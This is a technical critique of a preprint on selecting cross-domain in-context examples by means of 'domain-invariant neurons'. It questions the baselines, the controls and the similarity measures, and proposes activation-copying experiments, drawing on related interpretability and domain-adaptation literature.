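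A more serious problem with the comparison to other methods is that two baselines, X-ICL and Set-BSR, have identical scores in every cell of the tables in the preprint's first version. X-ICL adds written explanations to the examples, while Set-BSR chooses a set of examples that together cover the content of the question. Methods this different would almost never agree to a tenth of a point for every model and direction, so one set of scores is probably a copy of the other. Readers cannot tell from the tables alone which method produced them.

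Taken at face value, DIN-Retrieval's scores are on average 1.6 points higher than Set-BSR's, slightly less than the 1.8-point gain that Yan and colleagues claim over the best existing methods. The advantage is 3.4 points from GSM8K to FOLIO and between 0.5 and 1.6 points in the other directions. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the average advantage falls to about 1.3 points.

Some of this advantage arises because the baseline's examples lower the model's score. From GSM8K to PrOntoQA on Llama-3.1-8B, DIN-Retrieval beats Set-BSR by 7.6 points (88.6 against 81.0). Yan and colleagues report that X-ICL, which also scored 81.0, lost 7.8 points in this direction. If that loss is relative to zero-shot prompting, the model scored about 88.8 with no examples, and DIN-Retrieval did not improve on that.

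### The comparison with random dimensions

The zero-shot scores don't depend on the doubtful baselines. Yan and colleagues also ran DIN-Retrieval with randomly chosen neurons in place of the DINs, which better tests whether the selection matters. The table gives accuracy on FOLIO for two of the models.

| Model | No examples | Examples chosen with random dimensions | Examples chosen with DINs |
|---|---|---|---|
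| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8 | 59.5 | 62.8 |

For Llama, examples chosen with random dimensions gave 4.0 of the 6.4 points gained, so most of the improvement did not depend on DINs. For Qwen2.5-7B, examples chosen with random dimensions lowered accuracy, and those chosen with DINs raised it by only 1 point over using no examples.

The DINs did better than random dimensions in both models, by 2.4 and 3.3 points. This is the best evidence that the selection helps retrieval, but the margins are small for a test set of this size. If two prompts lead to different outcomes, one right and one wrong, on 20 per cent of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2 points. Running the model with several random seeds reduces the noise from sampling its answers, but not the noise from having only 500 questions.

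The DIN scores in this comparison are 0.6 and 0.7 points below the same models' scores in the main results, which suggests roughly how much repeated runs vary. A firmer comparison would be to draw many random sets of dimensions, as Yan and colleagues did in the pruning test, and see where the DINs fall among them.

If no single coordinate dominates, the cosine similarity over the control's 490 random coordinates is usually within about 0.05 of the similarity over the full hidden state, so the control still retrieves problems that resemble the question rather than random ones, with a little more noise. Llama's gain of 4.0 points could come from that resemblance, or from having any worked examples in the prompt.

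### What any worked example might provide

A worked example can improve a model's score by correcting the format of its answers. The prompts require a final line with exact wording, because a program extracts the answer from it. If a model without examples gets that line wrong in 5 per cent of its answers, and 60 per cent of those answers are otherwise correct, fixing the format alone raises accuracy by 3 points. A GSM8K solution ends in a number, so it can't show the model which letter means "unknown", but it can show the pattern of a few short steps followed by an answer. Counting the answers that the program fails to read would measure this effect.

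A companion study from the same group, *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), suggests that the type of example often matters little. Liu, Li and colleagues tested ordinary retrieval methods on six reasoning datasets. When the target was LogicalDeduction, a set of multiple-choice puzzles, maths examples from GSM8K raised Gemma-3-27B's accuracy by 7.0 to 11.7 points, depending on the retrieval method, and examples from three logic datasets raised it by 6.3 to 12.3 points. Since maths helped about as much as logic, the benefit may come from something that nearly all worked solutions share, such as writing out each step.

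These gains are probably somewhat inflated. For retrieval by embeddings (vectors from a separate model that represent a text's meaning), the scores in the main comparison match the best of the full results for one to four examples. Taking the best of four results gives prompting with examples an advantage over zero-shot prompting, which has only one result.

The retrieval method made little difference on average. Accuracy across models and directions was 66.6 per cent with embeddings and 66.7 per cent with BM25, a classic word-matching method, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.28). But the method mattered a great deal in some cases. PrOntoQA examples chosen by BM25 lowered the small Gemma-3-4B's score on LogicalDeduction by 19.7 points, while those chosen by embeddings raised it by 2.0.

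Liu and colleagues also tested GSM8K examples on FOLIO questions, the direction in which DIN-Retrieval gained most. The next table lists their FOLIO accuracies without examples and with two GSM8K examples chosen by embeddings, beside the DIN results for the same models.

| Model | No examples (Liu and colleagues) | Examples chosen by embeddings (Liu and colleagues) | Examples chosen with DINs (Yan and colleagues) |
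|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 65.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.1 | 71.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.1 | 71.1 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72.1 | 69.1 | 65.5 |

Two of the models did better with no examples in the companion study than with DIN-Retrieval in the original one, but the studies aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues always took the most likely next token, while Yan and colleagues sampled tokens at random from adjusted probabilities, which produces more varied answers. The test sets also seem to differ, because the companion study's FOLIO scores are consistent with 204 questions, not 500.

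Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.6 per cent zero-shot in one study and 61.8 in the other, with the same instruction for FOLIO. This 7.8-point difference is larger than the gain from DIN-Retrieval in any of the cases discussed here. If random sampling lowered the zero-shot score, examples could help by making the model more certain of its next token, so that sampling lowers the score less. Repeating the DIN experiment without random sampling would test this.

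Like Yan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to shared reasoning structure. They took LogicalDeduction questions that Gemma-3-27B answered correctly only with examples, and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to classify the structure of each question and example. Most of the retrieved examples fell into a few types, especially simple chains of steps, so matches between chain-like questions and chain-like examples are common by chance. The analysis also leaves out questions that the model still got wrong with examples, or got wrong only with them. If matching structures cause the improvement, matches should be rarer among those questions.

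### When a few dimensions decide the similarity

Cosine similarity has a further weakness if the DINs include a dimension that is large on every input, as they would if the selection rule standardises across a layer. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to three "rogue dimensions" often dominated similarity measures in earlier models such as BERT and GPT-2, although these weren't the dimensions that mattered most to the models' behaviour. The massive activations in Llama and Qwen models could have the same effect on retrieval.

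Take the 122 selected dimensions of one layer. One has the value 12 on every input, and the other 121 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. For two unrelated inputs, the products of the 121 ordinary values roughly cancel out, so the similarity is

$$\frac{12^2}{12^2 + 121\cdot 0.3^2} = \frac{144}{154.89} \approx 0.93.$$

Without the large dimension, the similarity would be about 0. Even if all 121 ordinary values were exact opposites in the two inputs, the large dimension would keep the similarity at about 0.86. A high score therefore doesn't show that a maths problem and a logic question have anything in common.

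This compression makes the scores misleading, but it does much less harm to the choice of examples when the large value is constant. If that value is exactly 12 on every input, it raises all the scores, and the other 121 dimensions still determine their order. That order is close to a ranking by the ordinary distance between the values in those dimensions.

A large dimension that varies for reasons unrelated to the content is worse. One example is a dimension that spikes only at the first token, whose average doubles when the text is half as long. Suppose a target question has an average of 12 in this dimension. One source problem also has an average of 12, and its other values have a correlation of 0.3 with the question's. Its similarity is about 0.951. A second problem is half as long, with an average of 24, and is otherwise unrelated to the question. Its similarity is

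$$\frac{12\cdot 24}{\sqrt{144+10.89}\,\sqrt{576+10.89}} \approx 0.955.$$

The unrelated problem ranks higher because it is shorter, which would give it the same advantage for every question. One could look for this effect by checking whether DIN-Retrieval keeps choosing the same short GSM8K problems.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each dimension over a collection of texts before measuring similarity. This would remove the constant 12 and give the length-dependent dimension no more weight than any other. *Toward Robust In-Context Learning* uses a related measure, the Mahalanobis distance, to keep its chosen examples diverse. This distance scales differences by how much the data vary in each direction and accounts for correlations between dimensions.

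### The missing controls

The most important missing control is a prompt with two randomly chosen GSM8K problems. If Llama-3.1-8B also scored about 60 per cent on FOLIO with those, the gain from random dimensions would not come from retrieval. A score near 56 would mean that similarity to the question matters, even when it is computed from random dimensions. The experiment would need many random draws, because any one pair of examples can be unusually helpful or confusing.

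Comparing retrieval based on the DINs with retrieval based on all the dimensions of the same layers would show whether selecting invariant ones helps. The full set may be hard to beat, because hidden activations may be good for choosing examples without any test for invariance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs*, report that a model's own neuron activations are more effective for selecting examples than embeddings from outside the model. If the full hidden state did as well as the DINs, the benefit would come from using the model's own representation rather than from agreement between domains.

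The remaining control is to remove the large dimensions from the DINs and run the retrieval again. If accuracy stays the same, those dimensions were not responsible for the result. If it falls to the accuracy obtained with random dimensions, the large dimensions probably produced whatever advantage the DINs had, perhaps by favouring short problems. Accuracy might also rise, since the ordinary dimensions would have more influence on which examples the model sees.

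## What agreement in activation says about shared computation

If a unit has similar activations in maths and logic, this is evidence of a shared computation only if the similarity would be unlikely without one. Yan and colleagues compare activations averaged over tokens, and two averages can be similar for many reasons other than a shared computation.

### Equal averages from different jobs

A residual dimension could take the value 4 at every number in a maths problem and 0 at all other tokens, while in logic puzzles it takes the value 8 at every "no" or "not" and 0 elsewhere. Its average would be 0.4 over a 100-token maths problem with ten numbers, and also over a 100-token puzzle with five negations. If the count of numbers has a standard deviation of 2 and the count of negations has one of 1, the averages also have the same spread in both domains, so even comparing the whole distributions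 would hardly distinguish them.

Retrieval based on this unit would pair puzzles full of negations with word problems full of numbers, which is unlikely to help with either. The unit's values on individual tokens would show the difference immediately.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that real units can be just as misleading. They ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and listed the ten sentences from each dataset that activated a unit most strongly. Their units were coordinates of the final hidden state, as DINs are. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what particular songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages reported dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Those from novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie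 out of a briefcase or pocket.

Annotators agreed on a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists for units, compared with 14 per cent of randomly drawn lists. But each unit showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets, partly because each dataset covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of the model's activation space. The activation values often did not reveal these differences. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a unit's top ten activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped in 38 per cent of cases.

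*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next word may be less prone to this illusion, especially when their top examples come from several kinds of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions that behaved consistently across datasets. They tracked how often 915 common tokens appeared as a unit's activation rose, and 1.9 per cent of the unit–token pairs had a steady trend in all four datasets. If the frequencies were randomly ordered, fewer than one in ten million pairs would show such a trend.

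So a single coordinate can behave consistently across very different texts. However, the tokens that most often showed a steady trend were quotation marks and words such as "can", "is" and "are". Counting tokens can only reveal trends in vocabulary, but this result is still a reason not to assume that the most consistent units are involved in reasoning.

### Cue words and shared format

Reasoning datasets share templates, closing questions and stock phrases. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether supposed reasoning features respond to the reasoning or to such phrases. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature has its own direction, usually spanning many residual dimensions.

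For each model and layer, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features whose activation rose most on reasoning text compared with ordinary web text. Inserting a few of each feature's most activating tokens into web text significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the features. This count is generous because it includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and uses the most effective of several ways to insert the tokens. In the three main models, 23 to 66 per cent of the features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

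They tested 248 of the remaining features using another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated a feature, and it paraphrased reasoning texts so that the feature barely responded. None of the features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "I need to figure out" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

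But cue words can be part of the reasoning. A unit that tracks negation should respond to "not" even in a recipe, so sensitivity to a token does not rule out a role in deduction. Ma and colleagues accept that cues and reasoning often go together, and they leave open whether reasoning is spread over many features. Their search for counterexamples also ran for up to ten rounds per feature. A positive control, such as a feature already known to track a reasoning step, would show whether any feature can pass this search.

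DINs are exposed to somewhat different confounds. Yan and colleagues' formulas average over the problem text without its solution, so phrases from worked solutions matter less than length, invented names and the closing question. The average also stops before the model has written any of its answer. The insertion test could easily be adapted by adding names and a closing question to a recipe and checking whether the DINs move towards their usual values on maths and logic problems.

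*How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Borile and Abrate, 2025) describes "confounding neurons" in programs that detect machine-written text. These neurons encode biases of a particular dataset instead of signs of who wrote the text. Intervening on them reduced topic bias and helped the detectors work on new domains. A search for agreement between domains would exclude many neurons that respond to the quirks of one dataset, but it would keep neurons that encode biases the datasets share.

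Confounds can also make a behaviour seem more concentrated in a few units than it is. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024) looked for neurons behind toxic answers in two language models. After adjusting for conversation topic, it found that toxicity was spread more widely over the feed-forward blocks. Adjusting for length and format could likewise show that a seemingly compact set of DINs is more spread out.

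### Single coordinates and learned features

The imagined unit that tracks both numbers and negations could easily arise in a model that spreads its features over several dimensions. Let $q$ be 1 at numbers and 0 elsewhere, and let $n$ be 1 at negations and 0 elsewhere. The unit's value is then $4q + 8n$. Suppose a second dimension has the value $4q - 8n$. The sum of the two values is $8q$ and their difference is $16n$, so later layers can read each feature separately by using both dimensions.

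The first dimension averages 0.4 in both domains and looks invariant. The second averages 0.4 in maths and −0.4 in logic, so it looks domain-specific. Searching one coordinate at a time would keep the first and reject the second, although both carry the same two features.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in a multilingual version of BERT and identified two further problems. One is that researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by how well a classifier can predict a property from the top ones, which confuses the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier. In some cases, one classifier did better with a deliberately reversed ranking than another did with its own best ranking. DIN-Retrieval has a similar problem, because its accuracy depends on the whole retrieval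 procedure as well as on the choice of neurons.

The other problem is that a model may encode information without using it. In most of their tests, Antverg and Belinkov could zero between 200 and 400 of the 768 coordinates, depending on the layer, without changing the model's output. They then shifted the top coordinates towards the values typical of another grammatical form. For Spanish gender, shifting 50 coordinates in an early layer made 49 per cent of the predictions wrong, and 37 per cent of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 made only 1 per cent wrong, and none of those errors was the right word in the wrong gender.

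A directed change can therefore reveal what a unit does even when deleting it reveals almost nothing. But the shift was extreme, moving the top coordinate by eight times the usual difference between the genders.

Their results also support the search for shared coordinates. The top 100 coordinates for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 in French had 70 in common, while random lists would share about 13. Spanish and French clearly share the property of grammatical number, but it remains uncertain whether maths and logic share a property.

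Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate features that single coordinates mix together, but their training penalises every active feature, which favours strong, stable cues over patterns that vary. Ma and colleagues demonstrate this bias in a simplified model. For example, a cue word might add 1 in one direction, while the reasoning adds values with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 100 other directions. The two parts then have the same squared size on average. If the penalty shrinks every value towards zero by 0.3, and sets values smaller than 0.3 in magnitude to zero, the cue keeps 49 per cent of its squared size and the reasoning keeps about 0.04 per cent.

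Training features to agree across languages does not necessarily make them better substitutes for each other. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for features that a model shares between languages when it solves the same maths problem. In layers 16 to 20 of Llama-3.2-3B, its new autoencoder raised the proportion of shared features from 5–6 per cent to 9–11 per cent. But in all five layers, copying these features from one language to the other disturbed the model's output more per feature than with the baseline autoencoder. The new autoencoder caused less disturbance than the baseline in only seven of 17 layers.

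Individual MLP neurons can separate kinds of task well if they are selected by their measured effect on the answer, as in the modularity study by Han and colleagues. Learned features are therefore not automatically better evidence than neurons.

### Matched features that fail to transfer

Features with identical distributions in two domains can still mean opposite things. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and are labeled 1 above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and are labeled 1 below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 otherwise classifies every input in both domains correctly.

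Now replace each input $x$ with the feature

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \le 0 \\ x-1 & \text{if } x > 0. \end{cases}$$

The features of both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no comparison of distributions can tell the domains apart. But source inputs now have the label 1 when the feature is above 1/2, and target inputs have it when the feature is below 1/2. For example, the source input −0.3 and the target input 1.7 both become 0.7, although their labels are 1 and 0. Any answer at 0.7 is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The same is true at every other point, so for any classifier the two error rates satisfy

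$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T = 1.$$

A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source domain is wrong about every target input.

The theorem by Ben-David and co-workers still holds, because the lowest combined error in its bound rises from 0 for the original inputs to 1 for the features. Calculating that error requires target labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the more general point that when the domains don't overlap, source labels and unlabelled target inputs are not enough to tell complete failure from success. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a case where matching the features produces a classifier worse than guessing, although ordinary training on the source domain would have transferred well.

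A DIN could have the same defect. Its averages might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, but be high for maths problems that require considering two cases and low for logic puzzles that require the same. Retrieval based on this neuron would match two-case puzzles with one-case maths problems.

The analogy is limited because $g$ discards the one fact that separates the domains, whether $x$ is positive, while a language model keeps thousands of other dimensions that can carry the difference between maths and logic. Yan and colleagues also measured accuracy on labelled target questions, so a complete failure to transfer would have shown up in their results. The counterexample shows that matching features aren't guaranteed to transfer, but it doesn't show that DINs fail to.

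A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes both domains have the same set of labels, which GSM8K (maths) and FOLIO (logic) do not. To apply it, one would first have to choose a property to label in both kinds of problem, such as requiring two cases. Zhao and colleagues prove that even then, perfectly matched features make some errors unavoidable if the property is much more common in one domain.

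### Testing the claim by copying values

Copying a unit's value from a maths problem into a logic problem tests more directly whether the unit serves the same function in both. *Test, then Route* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run a model on a base prompt and a donor prompt, copy the donor's hidden state at one layer and the last token into the base run, and check whether the answer changes. For DINs, they would copy only the selected dimensions.

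*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) notes that an inference such as "if P, then Q; P; therefore Q" is valid whatever P and Q stand for, so the same form can occur in any domain. For example, a maths problem and a logic puzzle can both need it. In the maths problem, a box with more than 10 pens costs 5 coins and any other box costs 3, so a box with 12 pens costs 5. In the logic puzzle, every bird in the north wood is a finch and every other bird is a robin, so Fae, a bird in the south wood, is a robin.

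If the selected units carry the information that the condition holds, copying their values from the 12-pen problem should change the answer about Fae from "robin" to "finch". The table lists this prediction with some controls.

| Values copied into the bird puzzle | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Selected units, from the problem with 12 pens | Changes to "finch" |
| Selected units, from the same problem with 8 pens | Stays "robin" |
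| Selected units, from a maths problem without a condition | No consistent change |
| The 12-pen values, shuffled among the selected units | No consistent change |
| Random units of similar size and variation, from the 12-pen problem | No consistent change |

The random units need the same matching as in a fair pruning test. The 8-pen donor addresses a different explanation, that the units are useful for processing any text. Replacing such a unit's value might disrupt the answer, but it would not change the answer to "finch" with the 12-pen donor and leave it at "robin" with the 8-pen donor.

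A graded score is more informative than counting changed answers. Let $L$ be the model's score for "finch" minus its score for "robin". The effect of copying is

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{copied}} - L_{\text{south}}}{L_{\text{north}} - L_{\text{south}}},$$

where "south" and "north" refer to runs in which Fae lives in each wood and nothing is copied. If $L$ is −3 for the south, 2 for the north and 0 after copying, then $R$ is 0.6, so copying produced 60 per cent of the change that moving Fae would. *Test, then Route* also ignores changed answers when the two options together have a probability below 0.30. That precaution would exclude a model that has started to answer "5", the price of the box.

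Answer templates could produce a false positive. Both problems give the answer for a true condition first, so the units might only carry an instruction to give the first answer. To separate the two explanations, the puzzle can be reworded so that every bird is a robin unless it lives in the north wood, where every bird is a finch. Copying should then still produce "finch" if the units carry the condition, but "robin" if they carry the position of the answer.

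Templates could also hide a computation that the model does share. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), answer format predicted transfer between tasks better than the tasks' meaning did, and tasks with the same meaning but different formats showed no transfer. A failure to transfer from numbers to names might therefore reflect a difference in answer format.

Another false negative can arise when a unit does the same job around different baselines. Suppose a true condition raises a unit's activation from 5 to 7 in maths and from 1 to 3 in logic. Copying the 7 into the logic puzzle raises the activation by 6 instead of 2. Adding the difference of 2 to the unit's existing activation avoids the problem.

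### What copying experiments have found

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) copies the values of selected neurons between runs on arithmetic presented as symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model failed in one format, copying the shared neurons' values from a successful run in another usually corrected the answer, while copying random neurons' values had almost no effect. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026), recovery exceeded 97 per cent for addition and subtraction when both runs used the same operation and the same numbers.

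Those matched runs also have the same answer, so the copied neurons might carry the result of the sum instead of the operation. The study includes donors with the same operation but different numbers, which test this better. But all three formats present the same arithmetic, so success would show that the neurons are shared between notations, not between maths and logic.

*Beyond Language* (2026) replaces a model's whole hidden state at the last token. When the researchers copied the state from English prose into mathematical notation, the model kept 65 to 73 per cent of its ten most likely next tokens. When they copied it from prose into code, the model kept only 16 to 22 per cent. These numbers are hard to interpret without a control that copies the state from text on an unrelated subject, because a copy that had no effect would score 100 per cent.

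*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) comes closer to testing whether domains share a specific computation. It uses cyclic tasks, such as calculations with days of the week, and isolates the part of the hidden state that depends jointly on two of the task's variables. The model maintained its performance when this part was replaced with its counterpart from another domain with the same cyclic structure. For interactions of three variables, how well the replacement worked varied between models and pairs of domains.

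Shan has the most thorough controls. The experiment uses integers from 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit binary strings. The model has to give the next item, the previous item or the mirror image in the list. For the number 3, Shan subtracts the hidden state for "next" from the one for "previous", then adds the difference to the hidden state for "next" at the letter i. If the difference encodes the operation, the answer should move from j towards h. A difference that encoded only the source answers, 2 and 4, could not cause this shift, because those answers correspond to c and e.

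Of 36 combinations of wording, domains and operations, only one passed in both the initial run and the confirmation run: the change from "next" to "previous" between integers and letters, under one of two wordings. It outperformed differences for the wrong operation and 32 random directions of the same size. The other 35 combinations don't all count against shared operations, because most never reached the causal test. In the confirmation run, the model performed the basic tasks reliably enough for that test in only six combinations, and three of those passed. The evidence is also limited to one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the method moves whole hidden states instead of selected units.

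Tests of transfer between more distant domains have weaker controls. In *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), intervening on components found using maths problems also affected coding and commonsense tasks. This is evidence of shared influence, but the components might support any kind of extended answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) helps identify such general support with a control that copies activations from the written reasoning for one question into a run on a different question. If the activations still help, their effect cannot depend entirely on the first question's numbers and names.

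None of these experiments copies a selected set of residual dimensions between a maths problem and a logic puzzle. In such an experiment on DINs, the choice of layer would matter. In Shan's experiment, the difference between operations was most useful in the 21st and 22nd of 28 layers, and the answer itself began to transfer from the 23rd. If that change happened at the same relative depth in Llama-3.1-8B, it would be at about the 26th of 32 layers, just before the six layers in which Yan and colleagues pruned DINs. Copying DINs in those six layers might therefore transfer the answer to the maths problem, such as the price of a box of pens, instead of the rule for finding it.
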